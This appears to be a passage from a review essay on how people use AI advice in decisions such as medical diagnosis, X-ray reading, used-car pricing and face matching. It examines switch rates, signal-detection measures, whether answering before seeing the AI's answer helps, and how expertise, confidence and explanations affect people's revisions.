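| 0 | 50% | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.43 (observed) | 62% | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 76% | 7.8 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 92% | 12.9 | 15.8 |

In the second row, the first and third views are both partly right. People in these datasets would gain nearly four points of accuracy by yielding more to the AI, as the first view predicts. But they would then be only half a point more accurate than the AI alone, so there would be little reason to involve them. A person adds much to an accurate AI only in the lower rows.

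The size of each part depends on which fault one imagines curing first. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* keeps the number of switches fixed and works out how much better people could have chosen them. People switched about 9.7 times in 100 cases. If every one of those switches had been a correction, they would have gained 9.7 instead of 4.5, so poor discrimination costs 5.2. The other 11.3 then count as the cost of switching too rarely. (Guo and colleagues' own benchmark is the best that anyone could do with the information available, which may be less than 21.)

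The two answers differ because the faults make each other worse. Someone with perfect judgment would lose a correction with every missed switch, whereas people with a d′ of 0.43 would gain only about a fifth of a right answer from each of the 20 or so extra switches needed to reach the best threshold. Persuading people to switch more is easier than giving them perfect judgment, so the first calculation is probably the more useful guide to what a change in attitude could achieve.

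It also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Always switching would produce 13 new errors per 100 cases instead of 2.6. If a new error counts for a third more than a correction, people already do as well as they would by always switching, and if it counts for more, they do better. Their apparent excess of caution may then be reasonable.

Averages over ten datasets also hide large differences. People judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87% of the time, so Berger and colleagues conclude that taking more advice would have helped a lot. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Always switching to the AI's answer would have lowered their accuracy by four percentage points. Their response bias was already close to neutral, so only much better discrimination between right and wrong advice could have brought a large gain.

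Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalyzed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Bansal and colleagues had made sure the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and suspected that explanations had led people to rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but calculate that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

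### An experiment that made people more willing but no more discerning

If the problem is that people struggle to tell right advice from wrong, giving them more to judge the advice by should help. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested one way of doing this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three independent car experts had supplied the right answers.

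The AI gave three assessments of each listing, one based on the photographs, one on the specifications (such as age and mileage) and one on everything together. Some participants saw only the overall assessment. Others also saw the two partial assessments, so they could see, for example, that the AI rated the price as fair based on the photographs but too high based on the specifications. Half of each group also received written explanations.

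Participants followed right advice 67.8% of the time when they saw only the overall answer, and 77.4% when they saw all three answers with explanations. But the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Splitting the advice alone accounts for much of both changes. Averaged over the groups with and without explanations, it raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, and lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%.

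Putting those averages into the signal detection formulas gives a d′ of 0.31 without the partial answers and 0.30 with them, while c falls from −0.36 to −0.51. With the partial answers, people were more willing to agree with the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes. These values aren't comparable with Berger and colleagues', because participants here saw the advice from the start and recorded no initial answer. Even someone who ignored the AI but knew about cars would tend to agree with it more when it was right.

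Accuracy still rose, from 61.8% with the overall answer alone to 66.9% with everything. The AI was right about 75% of the listings, so agreeing with it more often was bound to help, as Schoeffer and colleagues had pointed out in general terms. Anyone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the richer display had helped people evaluate the advice. (The effect of splitting the advice on accuracy, 2.2 points, was not statistically significant.)

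The change came entirely from listings where the two partial answers agreed. For those listings, showing the partial answers raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Where the partial answers conflicted, showing them made almost no difference to either rate. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time whether the partial answers agreed or conflicted, so agreement was no evidence that the AI was right. Both partial answers also came from the same AI model, so they could easily share a mistake.

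This is good evidence that people can treat agreement as confirmation even when it is uninformative. It is weaker evidence that they can't tell right advice from wrong, because the design deliberately gave them no useful new cue. Nobody told the participants what a conflict between the partial answers meant, and they never learned whether their decisions were right. They might have used conflict as a cue if it had been a sign of error and they had been able to learn this.

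People were better at judging a chatbot's answers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which combined feedback with payment for right answers. Payment alone may not be enough. Introzzi found in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, that larger financial stakes mostly made people take longer, without noticeably improving accuracy.

### Endoscopists who seemed to weigh the advice

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. They asked 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, to watch 504 video clips, each showing one growth. The doctors judged whether the growth was an adenoma, which can turn into cancer. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same clips again, this time with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. Laboratory analysis of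 the tissue had established the correct diagnoses.

The doctors' accuracy rose from 76.8% to 80.2%. When the AI was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times as high as before. When it was wrong, the odds fell by a factor of 1.85. A doctor with a 50% chance of diagnosing a growth correctly before the advice would therefore have a 78% chance after correct advice and a 35% chance after wrong advice. If the doctors had given the AI's advice the same weight whether it was right or wrong, the two factors should have been about equal.

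The doctors also adopted the AI's diagnosis often, in about 69% of 1,524 disagreements according to the published counts. That is more than twice the pooled rate in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, which include data from these doctors.

Reverberi and colleagues think the doctors succeeded because they could sense when the AI was unreliable. The AI displayed no confidence score, but its diagnosis could change or disappear as the video played, and the doctors seem to have taken this as a sign of uncertainty. They rated the AI's confidence in each diagnosis as well as their own.

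| | Very low confidence | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's initial diagnosis right, by own confidence | 64% | 69% | 81% | 85% |
| AI right, by the confidence doctors saw in it | 67% | 72% | 86% | 91% |
| Switch rate, by doctor's initial confidence | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
| Switch rate, by the confidence doctors saw in the AI | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |

Diagnoses were more often correct when the doctor or the AI seemed more confident. As one would hope, doctors switched more often when they were less sure of their own diagnosis and when the AI seemed more sure of its answer, but the AI's apparent confidence mattered much more. Even doctors who had been very sure of their first diagnosis gave it up in 60% of disagreements.

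The last row may exaggerate how much the doctors used the AI's hesitation, because they rated its confidence in the same session as their final diagnosis. A doctor who had already decided to reject the advice might have rated the AI as unsure for that reason. The study also had no group that watched the clips twice without the AI's diagnosis, so some of the 69% must be second thoughts from watching again. Neither problem obviously explains the whole difference between the effects of right and wrong advice.

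Whether the doctors discriminated well enough is a separate matter. They did better than blind switching, but in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis the tie-breaking arrangement still beat them, by 2.2 points for the ten experts and 1.1 for the eleven less experienced doctors. (The evidence for the second figure is weak.)

The experts were the less selective of the two groups. Their odds of a right diagnosis fell more after wrong advice and rose less after right advice. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts accepted wrong advice mainly when the AI answered "adenoma", because missing an adenoma is worse than raising a false alarm. A doctor who does this on purpose will seem bad at telling right advice from wrong in any analysis that treats all errors as equally bad.

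The contrast with the used-car experiment suggests that telling right advice from wrong depends on the cues people receive as well as on their skill. The AI's hesitation over a growth was a sign that it might be wrong, whereas agreement between its two assessments of a car was uninformative. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) develops this idea mathematically and shows that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI than with a more accurate one if the first AI's confidence is a better guide to its errors.

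Counting switches may also miss some of people's ability to tell good advice from poor, because in many real decisions they can take part of the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Participants chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure from a grid of options. In one comparison, the quality of the advice affected whether they picked a treatment one step away from the AI's suggestion, and these choices helped protect the quality of their decisions when the advice was poor. In another, how closely participants followed the AI's plans did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

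## Whether answering first protects right answers or entrenches wrong ones

People may judge an AI's advice better if they have to answer the question themselves first. Someone who has already worked through a case should notice sooner when the AI's answer doesn't fit the evidence. This is also easy to implement, since it only means showing the advice later.

Critics of answering first reply that people defend answers they have recorded. A radiographer who has typed "fracture" may stick to it when the AI correctly answers "no fracture", but might have read the image correctly if the AI's answer had been shown from the start. Both sides could be right, because answering first could protect some of a person's right answers and prevent some of their corrections. Whether it helps would then depend on which happens more often.

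### Two kinds of anchor

Anchoring is people's tendency to start from the first number or answer they see and adjust it too little. The AI's answer can be the anchor. A radiographer who sees "fracture" before looking closely at the image may only check whether it *could* show a fracture, which is easier than working out what it does show. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI-written summaries of user reviews, found that the summaries swayed people most when they came first. People who had already read the reviews often didn't change their opinion after seeing the summary.

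Joaquin (2023), in *The Debiasing Effects of Algorithmic Advice*, argues that a person's own first estimate can be an anchor too. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, add several reasons why people find it hard to reverse a decision. They may not want to waste the effort they have spent (the sunk cost effect), may feel uncomfortable about contradicting themselves (cognitive dissonance), and may give more weight to evidence that supports their choice (confirmation bias). People who reverse a decision also tend to regret it more, even when the reversal improved the result. Committing to an answer can have a strong effect. In Deutsch and Gerard's study, students gave way to a group far less often once they had written an answer down.

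Reluctance to reverse a decision protects both right and wrong answers. In signal detection terms, it raises the threshold for switching without making people better at telling right advice from wrong, so it helps only if they were switching too readily. If answering first also makes people study the evidence more closely, they should get better at telling the two apart, which would help regardless of how accurate the AI is.

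The AI still influences people who record their own answer first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, participants moved on average about halfway from their independent assessment to the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51). They moved towards the AI's answer whether it was better or worse than their own, and more strongly under time pressure.

### How much protection is enough

Answering first improves accuracy if it saves more right answers than it costs in corrections. The thousand-question example has 240 disagreements in which the AI is right and 140 in which the person is right. Suppose that answering first lowers the correction rate by 10 percentage points, which costs 24 corrections. To save 24 of the 140 right answers, it must also lower the harmful switch rate, the share of right answers that people give up after wrong advice, by 17.1 points. In general, accuracy rises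 only if:

Fall in harmful switch rate ÷ fall in correction rate > x ÷ y

Here x is the number of disagreements in which the AI is right, and y is the number in which the person is right. In the example, x ÷ y is 240 ÷ 140, or about 1.7.

A more accurate AI raises this bar because it can correct more of the person's errors and fewer of their right answers need protecting from it. If the person's errors and the AI's are independent, the bar equals the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's odds. The table shows the bar for a person who is right 70% of the time.

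| AI's accuracy | Only AI right, per 1,000 | Only person right, per 1,000 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 180 | 280 | 0.6 |
| 70% | 210 | 210 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 240 | 140 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 270 | 70 | 3.9 |
| 95% | 285 | 35 | 8.1 |

When an AI is very accurate, answering first may not improve people's overall accuracy, even if it protects every right answer. Suppose that people who see a 95% accurate AI's answer first would give up 40% of the right answers at risk. Preventing all of those losses would save 14 answers per 1,000, but a fall of only five percentage points in the correction rate would cancel that gain.

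The bar depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If giving up a right answer is twice as bad as missing a correction, the bar halves, to about 0.9 for the 80% accurate AI and 4.1 for the 95% accurate one. The bar can also rise. If answering first mostly prevents false alarms, and the corrections it blocks are mostly of missed cancers, it has to prevent many false alarms for each cancer that stays missed.

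### Why the comparison needs separate groups

People who see the AI's answer from the start give no initial answer, so researchers can't count how often they change their minds. To measure the effect of answering first, researchers have to randomly assign people to answer before or after seeing the AI's answer, or have the same people do different cases in each order. They can then compare final answers, separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong.

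Mishra and colleagues give a version of the break-even condition for this comparison. Their AI was right about 75% of the used-car listings, so accuracy stays the same if people follow right advice one percentage point less often and override wrong advice three points more often. The ratio between the two changes is the AI's accuracy divided by its error rate, so it is 4 for an 80% accurate AI and 19 for a 95% accurate one. These ratios are higher than those in the table because they cover all questions, including those on which the person and the AI would have agreed. In the example, the 24 lost corrections are 3% of the 800 questions the AI gets right, and the 24 saved answers are 12% of the 200 it gets wrong.

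### Judging defendants with wrong advice

In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. The program shows its assessment first, and the official confirms or modifies it. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The low rate might be due to anchoring, or officials might find most of the assessments reasonable.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) imitated this procedure with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. One group saw an assessment presented as an AI's, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgment once the assessment was off the screen. The other group gave their own judgment before seeing the assessment. The supposed AI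 was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong assessment. The first group hadn't yet received any advice, so the gap measures the harm that wrong advice did to the second group. To find out whether answering first protects people, we have to look at what the first group did when they saw the wrong assessment.

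Their accuracy then fell to 43.2%. At least 17 of the 49 people who had been right gave up their answer, a harmful switch rate of at least 35%. The other group, which answered with the assessment on the screen, was right 34.2% of the time, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Answering first may have a modest protective effect, but the experiment was too small to establish one.

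Few people adopted the AI's verdict (10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first). The published counts imply that 32 of those who judged first ended up at "medium". Someone who moves from "low" to "medium" after the AI answers "high" has compromised, much as people do with numerical estimates. A scoring rule that treats "medium" as wrong counts these compromises as errors.

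A second experiment, with 260 Spanish speakers, used nine cases with clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of them. After seeing its assessments, 31.3% of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the AI first. Even in fairly obvious cases, there is little sign that recording a judgment first protected people from the AI's errors.

Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first, that the AI then give a second opinion, and that another person examine any disagreement. This resembles the tie-breaking arrangement that Berger and colleagues simulated. Their results suggest why the other person matters, since people who judged the case well at first often changed their judgment.

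### Radiologists who hardly ever revised

The strongest evidence of entrenchment comes from specialists. Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output with the image, including a red triangle beside every finding the AI scored at 60% or higher. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the output and could then revise it.

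The eight veterinary radiologists who answered first changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, revising about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. By comparison, the endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' study adopted the AI's diagnosis in about 69% of disagreements. The radiologists who answered first were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they didn't spend noticeably more time on the images.

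Radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start marked 71% of flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered first. Nearly all of the difference came from findings that didn't need urgent care, where the rates were 76% and 65%. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into diagnosing critical conditions and paid less attention to the flags in those cases.

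To judge whether the AI's influence helped or hurt, the researchers looked at findings on which experts usually agree, since the right answers are most reliable there. When the AI was right, radiologists who saw its output first were right 96% of the time, and those who answered first were right 94% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. Answering first therefore gained two points of accuracy on the AI's errors for each point it lost elsewhere. The AI was 94% accurate across all findings. If it was about as accurate on these, it was right nearly 16 times as often as it was wrong, so answering first needed to gain nearly 16 points on the AI's errors for each point lost elsewhere to break even.

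These differences are imprecise because there were so few radiologists, and overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups (91% and 90%). Accuracy is also a poor guide because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything as absent would have scored about 93%. But the groups also missed similar shares of the findings that were present (16% and 17%), so there is no sign in either measure that answering first helped.

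### When the advice is always right

Joaquin's experiment shows that answering first can do harm when the AI makes no errors. The experiment was about conservatism bias, the tendency to react too little to new information. People with this bias overestimate weak companies' chances of success and underestimate those of strong companies.

In the experiment, 183 online workers played investors. After practicing on 18 companies, they estimated startups' chances of success from ratings of each startup's leadership, technology, market and competitors. Joaquin told those who would receive advice that the AI was 80% accurate, but its estimates were always correct.

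People without advice were off by 20.7 percentage points on average. Those who saw the AI's estimate before answering were off by 12.7 points, nearly two fifths less. Those who answered first and then saw the estimate were off by 18.6 points, about a tenth less than people without advice, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

This is good evidence that people can anchor on their own estimates, but it can't show that the AI should generally go first, because when advice is always right, every move towards it is an improvement. The threshold in the break-even condition is then infinite, since there are no cases in which only the person is right.

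Older experiments that Joaquin reviews support the idea that forming an opinion can get in the way of using advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had people estimate the calories in various foods. Some made their own estimate before seeing other people's. Others saw only other people's estimates and didn't know what the food was. The second group's final estimates were more accurate, presumably because they had no opinion to defend. Few real decisions can be made with so little information. A doctor, for example, can't advise a patient without knowing the symptoms.

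### When answering first brings people closer to the AI

An earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, found that people ended up closer to the AI's answer when they answered first than when they saw it first, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. The 531 lay participants read short descriptions of offenders, estimated the probability that each would be rearrested within three years, and gave a yes/no prediction. After 14 practice cases with feedback, they judged 25 more with help from a statistical model that was right about two thirds of the time. Some saw the model's probability with the description, and the rest answered before seeing it.

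People who had answered first ended up significantly closer to the model's estimates. The two groups performed almost equally well. Joaquin describes similar results from Rader and colleagues (2015), who asked people to guess the ages of strangers in photographs. When the advice was a typical guess, people who saw it first ended up further from it than people who revised an earlier guess. Rader and colleagues suggest that people who see a number first ask whether the true answer is higher or lower, which pushes them away from that number. When the advice was extreme, it acted as an anchor, and people who saw it first ended up closer to it.

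The same push may have affected the rearrest estimates, but the procedure is another possible explanation. Only the people who had answered first saw the model's number as new information and had an explicit chance to revise. They may have taken that chance as a hint that they should change their answers.

Participants who moved their estimates towards the model's rarely changed their yes/no predictions. Many predicted a rearrest even when they thought it well under 50% likely, so someone who lowered an estimate from 60% to 45% might still answer "yes". They also saw only the model's probability, not a yes/no answer.

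*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* questions whether the two orders were equivalent. In its reanalysis, the scores that an ideally rational decision-maker could achieve differed between the two groups, so similar raw scores don't mean the groups used the advice equally well. People who answered first lost less from following the model too often or too rarely overall, but slightly more from failing to tell when to follow it.

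### Advice that appears only after a disagreement

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on the same 86 people, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed one man or two. Participants judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer on screen from the start, and 40 in which the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

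People switched answers in 43.6% of the cases where the AI contradicted them. They corrected 59% of their errors when the AI was right and gave up 16% of their right answers when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of 1.22 by the signal detection formulas, nearly three times the figure for Berger and colleagues' ten datasets.

Kokje and colleagues report that people followed the AI's advice less often when they had answered first. But those people saw the advice only when their answer differed from the AI's, whereas the comparison set included many easy pairs on which people and the AI would have agreed anyway. Across all 40 pairs, final answers matched the AI's slightly more often when people answered first (91% versus 89%).

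The published percentages also show how accurate people were in each arrangement.

| | Right answers when AI was right | Right answers when AI was wrong | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer visible from the start | 94.0% | 71.7% | 92.3% |
| Own answer first | 95.7% | 62.4% | 93.2% |

Answering first helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, the opposite of what either side in the dispute would predict. The overall difference was not statistically significant.

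Shared errors explain much of the loss. In 66 of the 258 cases where the AI was wrong, people had already made the same error, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. In another 31, they gave up the right answer. When the AI's answer was visible from the start, people ended up sharing its error only 73 times, perhaps because seeing a doubtful answer made some of them look more carefully. The break-even condition does not account for this effect, since it assumes that the order makes no difference when the person and the AI would make the same mistake.

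In a separate experiment, Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose whether to see the AI's answer for each pair. They asked for it about a quarter of the time and followed it more often than when it appeared automatically. Their overall accuracy didn't change. People probably asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to spot a wrong answer.

### Whether people think harder when they answer first

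*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports the most favorable medical result for answering first. Physicians diagnosed cases without AI, with the AI's advice shown alongside the clinical information, or with the advice shown after they had made their own diagnosis. They were most accurate when they diagnosed first and least accurate without AI. Those who diagnosed first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and benefited more from good advice that contradicted them.

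The researchers asked the physicians to think aloud, which let them look for the reason. Physicians who diagnosed first examined the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. Supporters of answering first hope for this effect, since it helps people tell right AI answers from wrong ones and doesn't merely make them stubborn. But thinking aloud may have contributed, because a physician who has to explain a diagnosis to a researcher can't easily record a careless first answer, as a busy doctor might to get to the AI's.

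People in Sniezek and Buckley's 1995 experiment chose more accurately if they had answered before seeing advice, and the researchers also credited closer thinking. The advisers were no better informed than the people they advised, so people had less to lose by resisting their advice. Agudo and colleagues describe two later experiments with algorithms. Green and Chen (2019) found that people predicted defendants' pretrial behavior most accurately when they answered both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment, though *Who Goes First?* calls the gain marginal. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, those who had answered first did better than those who saw its answer from the start.

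The experiments' results may differ partly because participants put different amounts of thought into their first answers. In the rearrest study, half of the judgments took ten seconds or less, and a guess that quick probably doesn't help people much in evaluating a statistical model. But effort can't be the whole explanation, because the veterinary radiologists were specialists doing familiar work and still got little from answering first. None of the experiments varied the effort behind the first answer while keeping the task and the AI the same.

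A recent trial with managers, *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), won't settle whether answering first protects right answers or entrenches wrong ones, because every participant answers first in the decisive case. They then see misleading advice to finish a failing project. Only one group has previously received helpful advice, so the trial tests whether good advice makes people more willing to follow bad advice later. The registered plan was to recruit at least 200 people with leadership experience, but the trial finished with 102. The registry listed no results as of November 6, 2026.

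## Whether expertise, confidence or explanations improve revisions

Changing the order of the two answers seems to affect accuracy only modestly. Accuracy may depend more on who is answering, how sure they feel and what the AI shows them besides its answer. A factor helps people choose when to switch if it raises both the correction rate and the retention rate. If it raises one rate but lowers the other, it may only make people more or less willing to switch.

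### Experience on the job

In Rainey and colleagues' X-ray experiment, qualified radiographers got more out of the AI than students did. When it was right, the radiographers' accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points and the students' by 13.0. When it was wrong, the radiographers lost 4.3 points and the students 9.6. (The researchers' table describes these changes as accuracy before the AI minus accuracy after it, but the accuracies themselves show that its plus signs mean gains.)

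The radiographers also reported changing their minds less often than the students did, after 19.3% of the AI's answers compared with 32.7%. They gained more from fewer changes, which suggests that they were better at choosing when to change.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because participants first judged each image separately but gave their final answer for the whole examination after seeing every view. A fracture may be visible in only one view, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra images. The researchers also averaged accuracy across examinations, some of which only a few people had judged. Pooling all the answers reduces the students' loss after wrong advice to 6.4 points, compared with 4.1 for radiographers, who gave only 39 final answers after wrong advice.

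*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) compared separate readings instead of recording initial answers. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (artery bulges that can burst) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with an AI's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half the scans had at least one false mark, and the radiologists had to look at the marks before the original images.

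Without the AI, the three least experienced radiologists rated 63.3% of the falsely marked places "unremarkable", meaning they were certain there was no aneurysm. With the AI, they rated only 23.3% that way. For three moderately experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For three very experienced ones, it stayed at 63.3%. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography experiment, wrong suggestions also did the most damage among inexperienced readers.

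These figures include shifts from "certainly absent" to "likely absent", so part of the fall reflects readers becoming less certain rather than changing their diagnosis. Even so, the inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false findings they rated, up from 9 without the AI.

The same three readers also gained the most from the AI's correct marks. They found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. Their specificity, roughly the share of patients without aneurysms whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few scans the drop could be due to chance. The very experienced readers found 94% of the aneurysms alone and 97% with the AI, so they had almost no errors to correct. Their steady ratings show that they resisted false marks, but someone who ignored the AI altogether would have had nearly the same results.

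Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it. Deutsch and Gerard would have called this normative influence, and knowing more about aneurysms doesn't remove it.

### When experience brings only caution

Job experience doesn't guarantee more skill at a particular judgment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether remarks to students were effective praise, which should be specific and credit effort more than ability. The AI was right 80% of the time. Participants recorded no initial answers, but each also judged 20 remarks without the AI. On those, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the online participants 71.4%.

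When the AI was wrong, the tutors answered wrongly in 66.0% of cases and the online participants in 74.4%. When it was right, their error rates were 19.5% and 13.1%. These published averages include the remarks that people judged without the AI. Without those remarks, the error rates were 70% and 80% when the AI was wrong, and 18% and 11% when it was right.

The next table gives estimated correction and retention rates for the radiography and tutoring studies, based on changes in group accuracy. The estimates assume that nobody abandoned an answer the AI shared.

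| Group | Correction rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Radiography students | 23% | 84% |
| Qualified radiographers | 30% | 94% |
| Online participants judging praise | 52% | 44% |
| Tutors judging praise | 28% | 63% |

The radiographers corrected a larger share of their errors than the students did and gave up a smaller share of their right answers. The tutors kept more right answers than the online participants but corrected far fewer errors. Because the AI was usually right, the tutors' caution left them less accurate with the AI (71.6%) than the online participants (75.5%). Neither the tutors nor the online participants corrected errors at a higher rate than they gave up right answers, so there is no sign that either group could tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

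*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely to ignore correct advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, and novices were more easily misled. But Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference in how high and low performers used advice.

Real experts have a good reason to switch less. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the person's. Over 1,000 questions, someone who is right 90% of the time alone will make 80 errors that the AI could correct and give 180 right answers that it could spoil. For someone who is right half the time, the numbers are 400 and 100. The tutors behaved as if they were the more accurate person, although they were no more accurate than the people recruited online.

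### When confidence is a useful guide

A person who doesn't know whether the AI is right can still keep the answers they feel sure of and switch to the AI's answer on the rest. This works only if they feel surer when they are right than when they are wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* calls this sensitivity and distinguishes it from calibration, which is how closely confidence matches accuracy overall. Someone who gets 70% of questions right and feels 70% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but can't use that confidence to choose which answers to give up.

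In the thousand-question example, the AI is right in 240 of the disagreements and the person in 140. Suppose the person feels sure in half of these 380 cases and switches in the other half. If their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy, they correct 120 errors and lose 70 right answers, which raises their accuracy from 70% to 75%. If they feel sure of 112 of their right answers and only 78 of their wrong ones, the same number of switches corrects 162 errors and loses 28 right answers, which raises their accuracy to 83.4%, above the AI's 80%.

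Feeling surer about everything would not have this effect, because it would only make the person switch less.

People switch less often when they are more confident in their first answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students puzzles in which they had to find the missing panel in a grid of abstract shapes. The students recorded an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. In 206 disagreements, they switched 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%, after the researchers adjusted for whether the student and the AI were right.

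But the students had little reason for their average confidence rating of 3.66 out of 5, since they got only 37% of the puzzles right alone. Confidence was more useful among the endoscopists in Reverberi and colleagues' study, who were right more often when they felt surer.

*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. This can improve an overconfident person's calibration if the AI is less confident than they are, but worsens it if the AI is even more confident. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that overconfidence may distort people's initial belief and then make them give that belief too much weight after they see the AI's recommendation.

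### People who overrate themselves

*Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 experiment, studied the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at a task to overrate their performance. Its 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After the first six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

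| Estimate of own score | Correction rate | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too high | 27% | 27% |
| Accurate | 58% | 41% |
| Too low | 65% | 67% |

People who overrate themselves seem to do worse on both counts, but overconfidence may not be the reason. The researchers compared the estimates with people's *final* scores, after the advice. Someone who misses corrections and gives up right answers ends up with a lower final score, so any given estimate is more likely to be too high and to put that person in the top row.

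The top row's retention rate is also puzzlingly low. These people switched to the AI's answer in only 32% of disagreements, so they should have kept most of their right answers. The AI was wrong on only two of the six questions, and many participants may have had no right answer to keep on those questions. If the average counted those people as zero, retention would look much lower than it was.

About half of the participants then worked through four questions with feedback, including explanations of their mistakes. Their estimates of their own scores became more accurate. Among those who had overrated themselves, the correction rate rose from 24% to 36% and the retention rate from 29% to 52%, but neither increase met the researchers' strict standard for significance. Among those who had underrated themselves, the correction rate fell from 68% to 45% and the retention rate from 72% to 30%.

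The researchers suggest that the second group learned how good they were and began to feel superior to the AI. This could explain why they corrected fewer errors, but it should have made them *more* likely to keep their right answers. A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. People who do unusually well or badly on six questions tend to do closer to average on the next six, with or without a tutorial. Overall, people who received the tutorial did not perform significantly differently on the second set from those who didn't.

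### How explanations persuade

In principle, an explanation lets people check an AI's answer. If an AI predicts that a student will drop out and cites poor grades as the reason, a person who can see that the grades are good has a reason to reject the prediction.

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an initial answer, then saw the answer of an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each fact about the student had counted towards the AI's prediction, shown as a bar chart, text or highlighting in the data table.

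People switched answers in 42.9% of disagreements overall, including 48% of those where the AI was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. They therefore corrected about half of their errors and kept about two thirds of their right answers. The effect of the explanations depended on whether people had used AI before.

| Explanation and experience | Switched when AI was right | Switched when AI was wrong |
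|---|---|---|
| Text, no AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bar chart, AI experience | 53.0% | 59.0% |
| All participants | 48% | 34% |

The text persuaded people without AI experience almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. With bar charts, people with AI experience gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. Spillner and colleagues did not test these breakdowns statistically.

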